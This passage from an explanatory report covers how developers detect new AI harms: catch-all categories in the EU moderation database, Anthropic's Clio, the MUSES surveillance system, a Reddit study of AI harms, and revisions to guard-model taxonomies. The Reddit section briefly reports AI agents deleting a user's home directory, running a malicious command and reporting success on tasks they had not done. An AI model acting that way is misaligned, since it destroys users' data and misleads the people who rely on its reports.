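An anomaly at LinkedIn in September was much easier to interpret because its label was specific. The company had labelled a group of comments "negative effects on civic discourse or elections", and the delay before moderation indicated that they were posted in about mid-July, near the vote for President of the European Commission. Shahi and colleagues were confident that the anomaly was related to the elections. A specific label was not always enough to identify the cause. A LinkedIn spike in May clearly involved illegitimate job offers, but the researchers couldn't tell what had prompted it.

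*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers the same elections and argues that such data need enough context to separate real changes in moderation from changes in reporting. The database leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so researchers can't read the posts behind a spike. An AI developer can read conversations with its models, subject to its privacy rules, so it has a far better chance of explaining a rise. But if it published only the unplaced share, outsiders would be in the same position as the researchers looking at TikTok's suspended accounts.

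### What changed in July 2025

On 1 July 2025, "scope of platform service" became "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" in the EU's list of categories, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*. The Commission also dropped the categories for pornography and non-consensual behaviour and added four others, including cyber violence and consumer information infringements.

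The catch-all now includes keywords for nudity and adult sexual material, so many statements that used to fall under pornography probably belong there. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs's data, pornography made up 8.77% of statements. Moving all of them to the catch-all would raise its share from 49.06% to 57.83% without any change in what people posted or what platforms removed. Pinterest's catch-all share would rise far more, because pornography accounted for 80.95% of its statements. These increases are upper limits, since some of the material might go under cyber violence or the protection of minors instead.

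A comparison across that date therefore gives little information about harm. In early September 2026, the European Commission still listed the catch-all as the most frequently reported violation among 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days. That ranking combines all platforms, so Google Shopping may again have a large influence on it.

The change aligned the database with the EU's standard template for periodic transparency reports, which the European Commission says improves consistency. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they often disagree. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, while the database has about 170,000. Most of YouTube's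 entries in the database were for adverts, so the share of its entries in a catch-all category would mostly reflect adverts.

The same study found that TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and that X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days and then worked through a backlog. A count by filing date would make that backlog look like a rise. Counting by the date of each decision avoids this, though the most recent weeks will look too low until the late statements arrive.

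### Testing the list against the platforms' rules

A catch-all category may be overused because platforms choose it too readily or because the list lacks suitable alternatives. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, tried to examine the list on its own. They split 447 policy documents from 31 online services into passages and had the language model GPT-4.1 assign each passage to any of the EU's categories that applied. Using a model removes the legal exposure and filing costs that can lead a company to choose a vague label.

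Of the model's 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It was the largest category and the only one that appeared for all 31 services. The model often assigned it together with a specific category, including 352 times with scams and 313 times with intellectual property, although a true leftover category should rarely overlap with the others.

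The validation is weak. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages by hand. The model's precision, the fraction of its assignments that she agreed with, was 0.298 overall and 0.12 for the catch-all, where she rejected 23 of about 26 assignments. If both precision figures are right, the catch-all's share falls from 21% of all assignments to about 9% of the correct ones. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not choose the 75 passages to represent the whole collection, and she may have made mistakes in labelling them.

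The written definitions are better evidence. Ranucci and colleagues point out that the catch-all's subcategories include age-specific restrictions and goods not permitted on the platform, which overlap with the categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. More fundamentally, anything a platform's terms prohibit also violates those terms, so a company removing a scam can truthfully choose either "scams and fraud" or "other violation", and there is no rule for choosing between them. The list also has no category for rules that aren't about harm, such as seller verification.

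The study covers written rules, not moderation decisions, so the 21.4% doesn't measure how often platforms use catch-all categories. The study supports the view that the list contributes to the problem, but it doesn't show how much of the problem is due to platforms saving effort.

Ranucci and colleagues also write that over 99.8% of statements use the catch-all category, citing Kaushal and colleagues. This appears to be a misreading of the figure, which is the share of statements in which a platform gave its terms of service, not the law, as the *ground* for its decision. Ground and category are separate mandatory fields. If a platform removes a post encouraging self-harm for breaking the platform's rules, the ground is "incompatible with terms and conditions" and the category is "self-harm".

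Drolsbach and Pröllochs report that platforms cited their terms in 99.80% of 156 million early social media statements but chose the catch-all category, "scope of platform service", in only 49.06%.

### Eating disorder not otherwise specified

In psychiatry, a high catch-all rate contributed to a new list of categories. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, published in 1994, listed two main eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Patients who had a clinically significant eating disorder but met the criteria for neither received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified".

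Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues reported in 2007 on 170 consecutive patients with eating disorders. Eight had anorexia, 60 had bulimia and the other 102 (60%) had the leftover diagnosis. A clinician who followed the manual correctly would give most patients a diagnosis that meant only that they had neither anorexia nor bulimia.

The study also helps separate the rival explanations, and it points to a list that was badly drawn from the start. Careless labelling is an unlikely cause, because the researchers assessed the patients systematically. The leftover cases closely resembled bulimia in severity and duration, so the category did not mostly hold trivial complaints. Few of the patients would have moved to anorexia or bulimia under slightly looser criteria, and many had mixed features that neither diagnosis described. The conditions were not new either, since DSM-IV already listed binge eating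 disorder in an appendix as a subject for further research.

Fairburn and his colleagues used the size of the leftover category to argue for revision. DSM-5, which followed in 2013, made binge eating disorder a full diagnosis, lowered the required frequency of bingeing and purging in bulimia from twice a week to once, and dropped missed periods as a requirement for anorexia. It also split the leftover category into "other specified" and "unspecified" disorders.

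Ornstein and colleagues applied both DSM-IV and the proposed DSM-5 criteria to the same 215 young clinic patients, and the leftover share fell from 62.3% under DSM-IV to 32.6% under DSM-5. Because the patients were the same, a change in who came to the clinic can't explain the difference. However, nearly a third still had no main diagnosis, and Fairburn and Cooper had warned in 2011 that the proposed changes would only partly solve the problem.

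Researchers have also reported a rise in leftover diagnoses in non-clinical samples, which include people who have never sought treatment. One possible reason is that DSM-5 describes several partial or atypical disorders within the leftover group, such as atypical anorexia. A survey that looks for these may count people whom an earlier survey would have recorded as healthy. Similarly, a revised list of AI harms could cause more conversations to be classed as harmful, with many of the additional ones fitting no main category. A revised list can therefore lower the share in one population and raise it in another.

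The 60% share was a useful warning because it was high. A control chart with a baseline of 60% would not have raised an alarm while the share stayed there, even though most patients had no specific diagnosis. An alarm for sudden rises therefore needs a separate check on the level, such as reading the unplaced items once a year even when their number is stable. In the EU database, a high level was a reason to check the filing process and the definitions before looking for new harms.

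The warning also took a long time to have an effect. Binge eating disorder was already in the appendix of DSM-IV, but DSM-5 did not come out until 19 years later, six years after the 2007 study. Such a delay leaves many patients with an unhelpful label, but it does not make a long-standing gap grow. A new harm that doubles every four weeks, however, would become eight times as common in 12 weeks.

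## Grouping the unplaced items to find a new harm

The number of unplaced items can suggest a problem, but a developer has to read the conversations to learn what it is. In the week with 140 unplaced items instead of the usual 100, the share is 7% whether the extra 40 are unrelated or are all requests for help with the same unfamiliar scheme. Grouping the items can also trigger the alarm sooner, by up to 11 weeks in the earlier calculation of delays.

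People can group a few hundred items by hand. Aegis 2.0 sorted annotators' free-text descriptions into nine categories this way. Larger collections need software. Anthropic's Clio groups chatbot conversations, the MUSES system groups complaints from New York City emergency departments, and a study by Google researchers groups Reddit posts about AI.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

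1. A model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each question is called a facet. Some facets, such as the number of turns, need only a simple count.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings.
3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for the group.
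4. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

For example, one user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put the conversation in a group titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups. The algorithm places a centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. It is trying to minimise the total squared distance

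$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{c}\lVert e_i-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

where e_i is the embedding of conversation i and μ_c is the centre of group c. Every conversation has a nearest centre, so there is no leftover group. A harm with only five conversations will usually join a larger group nearby instead of getting a centre of its own. Forced fit can therefore happen even without a fixed list of categories, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can work poorly for rare topics.

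### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the chats without seeing the topics, then matched each group to the closest topic. This put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful or inappropriate subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test chats worse.

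Neither test measured whether Clio can discover a new topic. The researchers supplied the list of topics for the final step, and each topic had about 1,000 chats on average, while a harm that had just appeared might have only a handful of chats.

The team also checked Clio's output on real conversations by hand. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of the groups made from ordinary conversations and 96% of those made from conversations flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. The most common fault in the flagged groups was a title that described the harm too generically. This matters little in a survey of how people use Claude, but it could hide a new harm. If Clio titled a group "Help with deceptive messages", an analyst would have no reason to suspect that it contained a new kind of scam.

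### What Clio found that classifiers had missed

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam (*Clio*, 2024). The Clio tool had put their requests for keywords on one topic into a single large group. No individual conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. Clio also exposed accounts using an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play and others reselling access to Claude.

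Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Before the US elections that year, it had Claude select conversations about American politics, grouped them, and had staff review the groups for unknown harms. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

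Anthropic's rules already prohibited the abuse in all of these published examples. The examples are good evidence that grouping can reveal new patterns of known abuse, but none of them shows a group of conversations leading to a new harm category.

Clio can also help with harms that never reach the unplaced pile because a guard model calls them safe. Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each group's average rating with the fraction that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers looked for errors:

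- The classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text.
- They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.
- They wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their own CVs, and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures.

Comparing averages works only if the harmful conversations make up much of their group. If 5 conversations in a group of 100 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.2, and the group looks harmless.

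### Privacy thresholds and rare harms

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a very small group could reveal someone's identity. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio can leak private information, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example.

Suppose the developer with 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 10,000 are harmful, runs such a system on a random quarter of them. The sample contains 2,500 harmful conversations, so a new harm becomes visible only when it reaches 2% of harmful traffic, or 50 conversations in the sample. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every four weeks, that takes about 17 weeks, slightly longer than with the plain control chart. Grouping all 1,000,000 conversations would cut the delay to about nine weeks and cost roughly $490, based on Tamkin and colleagues' example, in which a run on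 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Anthropic switches these thresholds off for safety investigations. A few authorised staff can then see small groups and trace them to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues do not consider Clio useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it works by finding patterns across many conversations.

Anthropic has another system that is better suited to isolated cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, usually for one account at a time. The model's instructions list known harms but also tell it to flag clearly harmful use that the list does not cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list. This is close to an alarm for a single unplaced item,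 since it doesn't require anyone else to have done the same thing.

### Clio's successor and Google's version

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, published in August 2026, describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only the resulting categories and counts. When categories reveal violations of Anthropic's policies, its Safeguards team receives the aggregated data.

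Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns, based on the pilot, that Claude will name a problem even when nothing is wrong if the question requires one for every conversation. Anthropic recommends letting Claude give an answer such as "nothing notable", or first selecting conversations with a separate classifier. Group titles also tend to overstate harm. For example, ordinary legal guidance may be titled "uncredentialed legal advice". This is partly deliberate, since the prompt for writing titles slightly favours groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

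Grouping the same data twice will also produce different groups, and Anthropic advises against using group sizes to estimate how common a harm is. A developer therefore can't regroup its traffic every week and chart how fast one group grows. The earlier calculation of delays assumed that every recognised case of the new harm would fall into the same group each week. To make that roughly true, the developer could use the first run to find the group, write a definition for it, and have a classifier count matching conversations from then on.

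Privacy protections may make small groups harder to detect. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies with outside researchers. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the results. Google has since applied it to requests for its Nano Banana image model, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The guarantee protects users, but a system that hides any one person's influence can't reliably report a harm that involves only a few people.

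### MUSES: looking for what the old topics do not explain

Clio groups all the conversations it receives, so most of its groups describe familiar activities. MUSES is designed to set familiar cases aside. Nobles, Lall and colleagues developed it for a problem much like a stale taxonomy, in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (2022). Health departments sort emergency-department complaints into syndromes such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness. Cases of a new illness may go unnoticed within a common syndrome or be scattered among several.

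Each complaint is a short note by a nurse, such as "cough and nasal congestion × 2 days". MUSES uses a topic model, which treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities and a complaint as a mixture of topics. One topic might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". The system first learns 25 static topics from past complaints. It then holds them fixed and learns 25 emerging topics from the most recent three hours. The probability of word w in complaint d is

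$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{25}\theta_{d,k}\,\varphi_k(w)+\sum_{k=26}^{50}\theta_{d,k}\,\varphi'_k(w)$$

where θ is the weight of each topic in the complaint, φ gives the word probabilities in the static topics, and φ′ gives those in the emerging ones. Since the static topics can't change, the emerging ones adapt to words and combinations that the static ones explain badly. The equation has the same form as Garg and colleagues' mixture of known classes and one new class, and it has the same weakness when the new class resembles an old one.

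MUSES assigns each complaint to its most probable topic and then searches for unusual concentrations. It checks each emerging topic over periods of one to three hours, at one hospital or all of them, for different age ranges and for men, women or both. For each combination, it compares the number of cases, C, with the number expected from the previous 28 days, B. The score is

$$F=C\ln\frac{C}{B}+B-C\quad\text{if } C>B,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

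The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the count's probability if the true rate had risen to C and its probability at the normal rate, assuming that cases follow a Poisson distribution. If a hospital expects one case and gets nine, the score is 11.8. If it expects 100 and gets 108, the same eight extra cases score only 0.3. A small group with a low baseline can therefore stand out even when the total hardly changes. Among so many combinations, some will score highly by chance, so the system also uses randomised data to test whether the highest score is significant.

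A chatbot developer could run a similar search with products, countries and account types in place of hospitals and ages. It would probably want to replace the topic model with embeddings like Clio's, which work better when users describe the same harm in very different words.

### What the epidemiologists thought of the results

Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They compared it with a method that detects sudden increases in single keywords. Epidemiologists at the city's health department rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method without knowing which method had produced each cluster.

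| Result | MUSES | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters in the top 500 | 320 (64%) | 246 (49%) |
| Clusters needed to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
| Highly relevant clusters in the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

The epidemiologists would have to read 59 meaningless clusters to find 100 meaningful ones with MUSES, and 125 with keywords. But a cluster counted as meaningful as long as its cases belonged together. Of the top 200 clusters from MUSES, 102 were meaningful but of little interest to the department, including 28 about motor vehicle accidents. Only 13% were worth a possible investigation.

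The researchers therefore let users mark a topic "to ignore" or "to monitor". MUSES adds both kinds to its fixed topics but searches only the monitored ones for clusters. In a second blinded test, covering 38 weeks of 2016, the version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters and the original found 32. The number of clusters resembling ones that users had already dismissed fell from 78 to 3. Even with feedback, the epidemiologists read about 27 clusters for each highly relevant one, assuming they rated five from each version every day.

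Dismissing a topic is also risky, because a routine complaint can become important. In the week after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, MUSES found clusters of emergency department patients seeking dialysis and methadone, because the storm had closed the clinics that normally treated them. Without that context, dialysis visits might seem like a topic to ignore.

### Forced fit during the COVID-19 outbreak

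The researchers later ran MUSES on data from New York's first wave of COVID-19. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters between March and June 2020 were related to the disease. Only 10 of the clusters used a word such as "covid" or "coronavirus", so the system could detect the outbreak from symptoms alone.

However, it was not an early warning. The city confirmed its first case on 1 March, and among the 33 clusters, the first clearly related to COVID-19 was from 18 March. Ranking by score favours large clusters, so smaller ones may have appeared earlier but ranked lower. But Nobles and colleagues found that the static topics absorbed complaints of cough and fever in much of the data. The model formed new topics around those familiar words only when many patients arrived together. On 17 March, it found a cluster of 42 patients at one hospital with smoke inhalation or a cough. This is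 very large for a smoke inhalation cluster, and the researchers suspect that some of the patients had COVID-19.

A chatbot harm worded like ordinary fraud would probably be absorbed in the same way until it became common. Unusual wording makes a small cluster much easier to find. In one example, MUSES ranked a cluster of nine people who had drunk tainted coffee above every other cluster in view.

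### Building a list of harms from Reddit posts

Both systems depend on records that an organisation already holds. *Move Fast and Mend Things* instead uses public posts. It collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to select about 575,000 that described harm from AI or serious worry about it.

The model then summarised each post and extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks", producing 1.6 million in total. The researchers had the model merge them in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained, then gave it the 20,000 most common in a single prompt and asked for a two-level list. The resulting list has 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Each subcategory's definition covers how the harm arises, how it affects people and where the category ends. Finally, the model assigned every post to one or more categories.

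Language models can produce named, defined categories at this scale, whereas older clustering methods often return only sets of keywords. But the researchers dropped the 23,000 least common concepts, and a new harm is most likely to start among those.

They checked each stage by hand:

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting posts about AI harm | 100 posts | 70% of selected posts were correct; recall of 97% |
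| Summarising | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% complete |
| Assigning categories | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89.2% of labels correct |

The two people who checked the categories initially agreed on only 71.7% of posts, so some of the categories are probably hard to tell apart.

The recall figure is likely too high for the full collection. The sample contained 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected, and judging by the reported figures, one of the rejected posts did describe an AI harm. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber selected ones by about nine to one. If 1 in 50 of those rejected posts also described an AI harm, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was nearer 80%. One error in 50 is a very weak basis for an estimate, but it shows how a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts can overstate a filter's recall when the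 filter rejects most posts.

### What the Reddit list contains and lacks

The researchers compared their Reddit list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from published research into 24 areas. Their list fully covered 13 of these, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the welfare of AI systems and the centralisation of power. Among the partial matches, the list includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. Some posts did discuss these subjects, but too few for the model to give them a category. A method that ranks harms by how often people mention them will leave out rare ones, even if they are severe.

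The Reddit list also has harms that the MIT list lacks, such as opaque pay algorithms for delivery drivers and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. About 8,500 posts expressed this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good.

Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of the posts, as more people began using tools that could act on their computers. One agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away. Another ran a malicious command contained in an installation error, which let a hacker into the computer. Other users complained that agents had reported success on tasks they had not done. The researchers conclude that people worry about what agents can do and also about whether they can tell what an agent has done.

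The study reports that such changes were visible in the data within days. That is true of the spikes in grief, but the researchers built their categories afterwards, from all 18 months of posts. Noticing that a category is missing is much harder than counting posts in an existing one, and the researchers did not test how soon their method would have created a category for grief in August 2025.

### What outside reports add, and whom they miss

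A company's logs contain conversations, but many harms happen outside them. A woman whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image may never have used the product. A patient whose doctor pastes her records into a chatbot won't appear as a user either. People also describe what happened after a conversation. One user, for example, deleted an account but remained terrified that intimate chats would leak. When a company withdraws a companion chatbot, that decision causes the distress, and every earlier conversation may have been unobjectionable.

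Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not systematically test the model in languages other than English. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. The largest category, at 45% of posts, is general frustration with AI products, which may make more serious complaints harder to find. The posts are unverified, and some may be AI-generated.

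Public complaints are a better source for harms to users than for deliberate misuse, because victims and worried users have reasons to post, while people who use a chatbot to commit fraud generally don't. Anthropic also monitors hacker forums and messaging platforms where people planning abuse might talk, to try to find some of the misuse that complaints miss.

### Comparing the systems

The three evaluations measured different things, so their figures can't be ranked directly.

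| | Clio | MUSES | Reddit study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on how often staff run it; no published detection delay | Runs in 20 to 30 minutes a day; first clear COVID-19 cluster in the top 33 came 17 days after the first confirmed case | Spikes visible within days once a category exists |
| False alarms | About 3% of conversations in the wrong group; titles tend to overstate harm | 36% of the top 500 clusters were not meaningful | About 30% of selected posts were not about AI harm |
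| Human effort | Staff review suspicious groups and sometimes the accounts behind them | A few minutes a day, plus any investigation | Researchers checked several hundred posts; the model cost $3,515 |
| Rare harms | Research runs hide small groups; safety runs can still miss single cases | Can find a few cases with unusual wording, but may absorb familiar wording | Uncommon themes get no category |

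MUSES comes closest to what a developer needs for unplaced items, because it sets known topics aside, compares each group with its own past and learns which results to ignore. Combining that design with Clio's embeddings seems promising, though these studies did not test it.

Grouping the unplaced conversations may not require elaborate software. In the running example there are 500 a month, and Sumers and colleagues report that hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt. A developer could ask a model to propose groups and have a person read several conversations from each. Software is more useful for the next step, searching the other 999,500 conversations for more of the same harm.

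## Revising the taxonomy and keeping the figures comparable

Suppose that in 200 of the month's 500 unplaced conversations, a user mentions in passing that somebody is hurting them, as the child with the injured arm did. The developer has four options.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Effect on the unplaced share |
|---|---|---|
| Add a category | The harm needs its own response and labellers can recognise it | Falls |
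| Widen an existing category | The existing response works, as with a new scam that the fraud team can handle | Falls, while the old category grows |
| Split an existing category | Its conversations need two different responses | None |
| Leave the group in the catch-all | The harm is mild and rare, or nobody can define it yet | None |

Whether to add a category or widen an existing one depends mostly on whether the harm needs a different response. Widening the nearest category, violent crimes, would not help here, because the model would refuse victims' requests.

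Severity and volume determine how urgent the change is. Two hundred conversations are 2% of the month's harmful traffic, but a harm this serious would justify a new category even with ten. A minor nuisance that appeared in ten conversations could wait for the next review.

Labellers must also be able to tell the new harm from similar material. To check this, the developer can write a draft definition and mix 100 of the conversations with 100 near misses, such as short stories about abuse. Two labellers then sort all 200 independently. The category is usable if they agree on 185, but the definition needs more work if they agree on only 130, which is not far above the 100 expected from random guessing. Suppose they agree on 185 and the developer adds a category called "disclosure of abuse".

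### From MLCommons version 0.5 to AILuminate 1.0

MLCommons's hazard list is a good public example of a revised taxonomy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gave priority to hazards that met at least one of three criteria: wide international recognition as illegal, heightened risk to society, or heightened risk to individuals. All three are about severity, so a hazard could qualify however rare it was.

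Version 0.5 had 13 hazards, seven of them with tests, while AILuminate 1.0 has 12, all with tests. The only top-level change was merging elections into specialized advice, but the hazard definitions changed more.

| Subject | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A separate hazard | Part of specialized advice |
| Cruelty to animals | Not among the examples | Violent crimes |
| Hacking | Not among the examples | Nonviolent crimes |
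| Psychological abuse | Excluded from violent crimes, and not among the nonviolent examples | Nonviolent crimes |
| Nonsexual child abuse | Listed under nonviolent crimes, but physical abuse counted as violent | Violent crimes |
| Prostitution | Sex-related crimes | Not among the examples |

These lists are only examples, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the benchmark permits something. But because annotators rely on examples, counts of "nonviolent crimes" under the two versions would measure slightly different things.

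AILuminate probably merged elections into specialized advice because it judges electoral, financial, medical and legal advice by much the same test, which is whether the reply carries a disclaimer. Vidgen and colleagues had already planned to put unintentional harm under specialized advice, and AILuminate's definition of that category now covers claims that dangerous activities are safe.

MLCommons also considered adding bias as a hazard but did not. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study of bias that compares how positive the replies are to pairs of prompts differing only in gender. A labeller who sees only one reply can't make that comparison, so bias would be a poor category for labelling single conversations.

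Later releases of AILuminate have changed its languages and tests more than its list of hazards. Version 1.1 added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons now also offers a Chinese version and a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), with the same number of hazard categories.

### The Llama Guard versions

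Meta still uses the older list. *Llama-Guard-3-8B* gives the model's 14 categories as the 13 MLCommons hazards plus code interpreter abuse, which Meta added because the model also had to screen requests to run code. On Meta's internal test for this added category, the F1 score rose from 0.683 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.885 for Llama Guard 3, and the false-positive rate fell from 67% to 12.5%. Because Meta used the same test for both models, the improvement can't be due to a change in what counts as abuse.

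Meta's Llama Guard 4 has the same 14 categories, still including a separate one for elections. Llama Guard flags incorrect information about voting, while MLCommons's AILuminate checks for a missing disclaimer. A reply that gives the wrong election date with a disclaimer therefore breaks only Meta's rule, and a reply that gives the correct date without one breaks only MLCommons's.

Some category definitions have also changed while their names stayed the same. Category S12, sexual content, covers "erotica" in the Llama Guard 3 card. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which documents Llama Guard 4, adds depictions of nude adults. A chart of S12 counts across the two versions would not show this change.

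### Guard models that read the policy

Adding a category to a guard model usually requires collecting examples and retraining the model, as Meta did for Llama Guard 3. Some newer models take a written policy as input each time they label a conversation. With these, staff can add a category by writing a definition and testing it on a few hundred labelled conversations, without retraining.

OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller 20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, while OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. Under this strict scoring, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about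 47% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

Newer results show that the difficulty depends heavily on how the rules interact. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with three kinds of policy and asked which rules each conversation broke. The first kind had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote such rules using invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew.

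| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the model found exactly the right set of broken rules, usually five to seven. Real harm taxonomies contain exceptions too. In version 0.5, for example, a violent sexual crime counts as sex-related unless the victim is under 18, in which case it counts as child sexual exploitation. A developer using a small guard model should therefore probably ask about "disclosure of abuse" as a separate question, though each extra question adds to the cost.

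Training can help with long policies. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check AI agents. The model found the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of their own test cases, and it did just as well on policies with 51 to 100 rules. But half of the cases broke no rule, so always answering "no violation" would have scored 50%. On DynaBench, a benchmark from other researchers, the model scored 70.7%, while always answering "no violation" would have scored about 51%.

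Models may apply a new category more accurately than a changed one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba that had an F1 score of 0.91 on newly added rules for online shops, but 0.75 when the instructions widened or narrowed an existing category. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.77 and 0.67, and nearly half of its flags in the second test were wrong. The two tests used different material, which may account for part of the gap.

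A model may not follow the new wording, so this is worth checking. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does so for images by keeping the image the same and changing only the policy, in cases where the correct decision changes too. A developer could run the same test on stored conversations before relying on the model to relabel past traffic.

OpenAI mentions two other limits of having a model read a policy for every item. This method can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples, and it is slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its Safety Reasoner examines, so a new harm that those classifiers miss never reaches the Safety Reasoner.

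### Avoiding a break in the series

Adding a "disclosure of abuse" category places 200 of the 500 unplaced conversations. The unplaced share falls from 5% to 3%, although the number of people being hurt has not changed. DSM-5 similarly lowered the leftover share among the same 215 patients.

As with a new guard model, the developer can isolate the effect of the change by labelling one sample under both the old and new lists. Suppose labellers do this for 2,000 harmful conversations, without seeing the earlier labels.

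| Label under the old list | Same label under the new list | Moved to disclosure of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unplaced: 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Violent crimes: 160 | 140 | 20 |
| All other categories: 1,740 | 1,740 | 0 |

This conversion table should accompany the first figures under the new list. It shows that a third of the disclosures had been counted as violent crimes under the old list, so the share for violent crimes falls from 8% to 7%. Without the table, a reader might conclude that violence had declined and that a new harm had suddenly reached 3% of harmful traffic.

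Using the same sample for both lists also makes the comparison more precise. The estimated drop of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.31 points, compared with 0.62 for two separate samples of 2,000. Some labels change whenever people relabel the same items, so people should also label part of the sample twice using the old list.

Converting all the earlier figures by multiplying them by 0.6 assumes that the unplaced items were always of the same kinds. If the company had 460 unplaced conversations in a month a year ago and only 10 were disclosures of abuse, the correct figure under the new list is 450, not the 276 that multiplying by 0.6 gives. Relabelling a stored sample from each past month avoids this error. If the company has deleted the old conversations, it can publish figures under both the old and new lists for a few months and leave the earlier figures unchanged.

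The sample should include conversations that reviewers labelled safe. Suppose reviewers used to label 400 disclosures a month as harmless homework questions or small talk. Counting them under the new list raises the harmful total by 4%, from 10,000 to 10,400, even though harm itself has not increased. The unplaced share falls slightly further, to 2.9%.

The alarm limit needs to change as well. With a baseline of 3%, the three-sigma limit for a weekly audit of 2,000 items falls from 130 to 83. In the earlier example of a harm that doubles every four weeks, the expected count would set off the alarm after about 14 weeks with the new limit, or about 21 if the developer forgot to update it.

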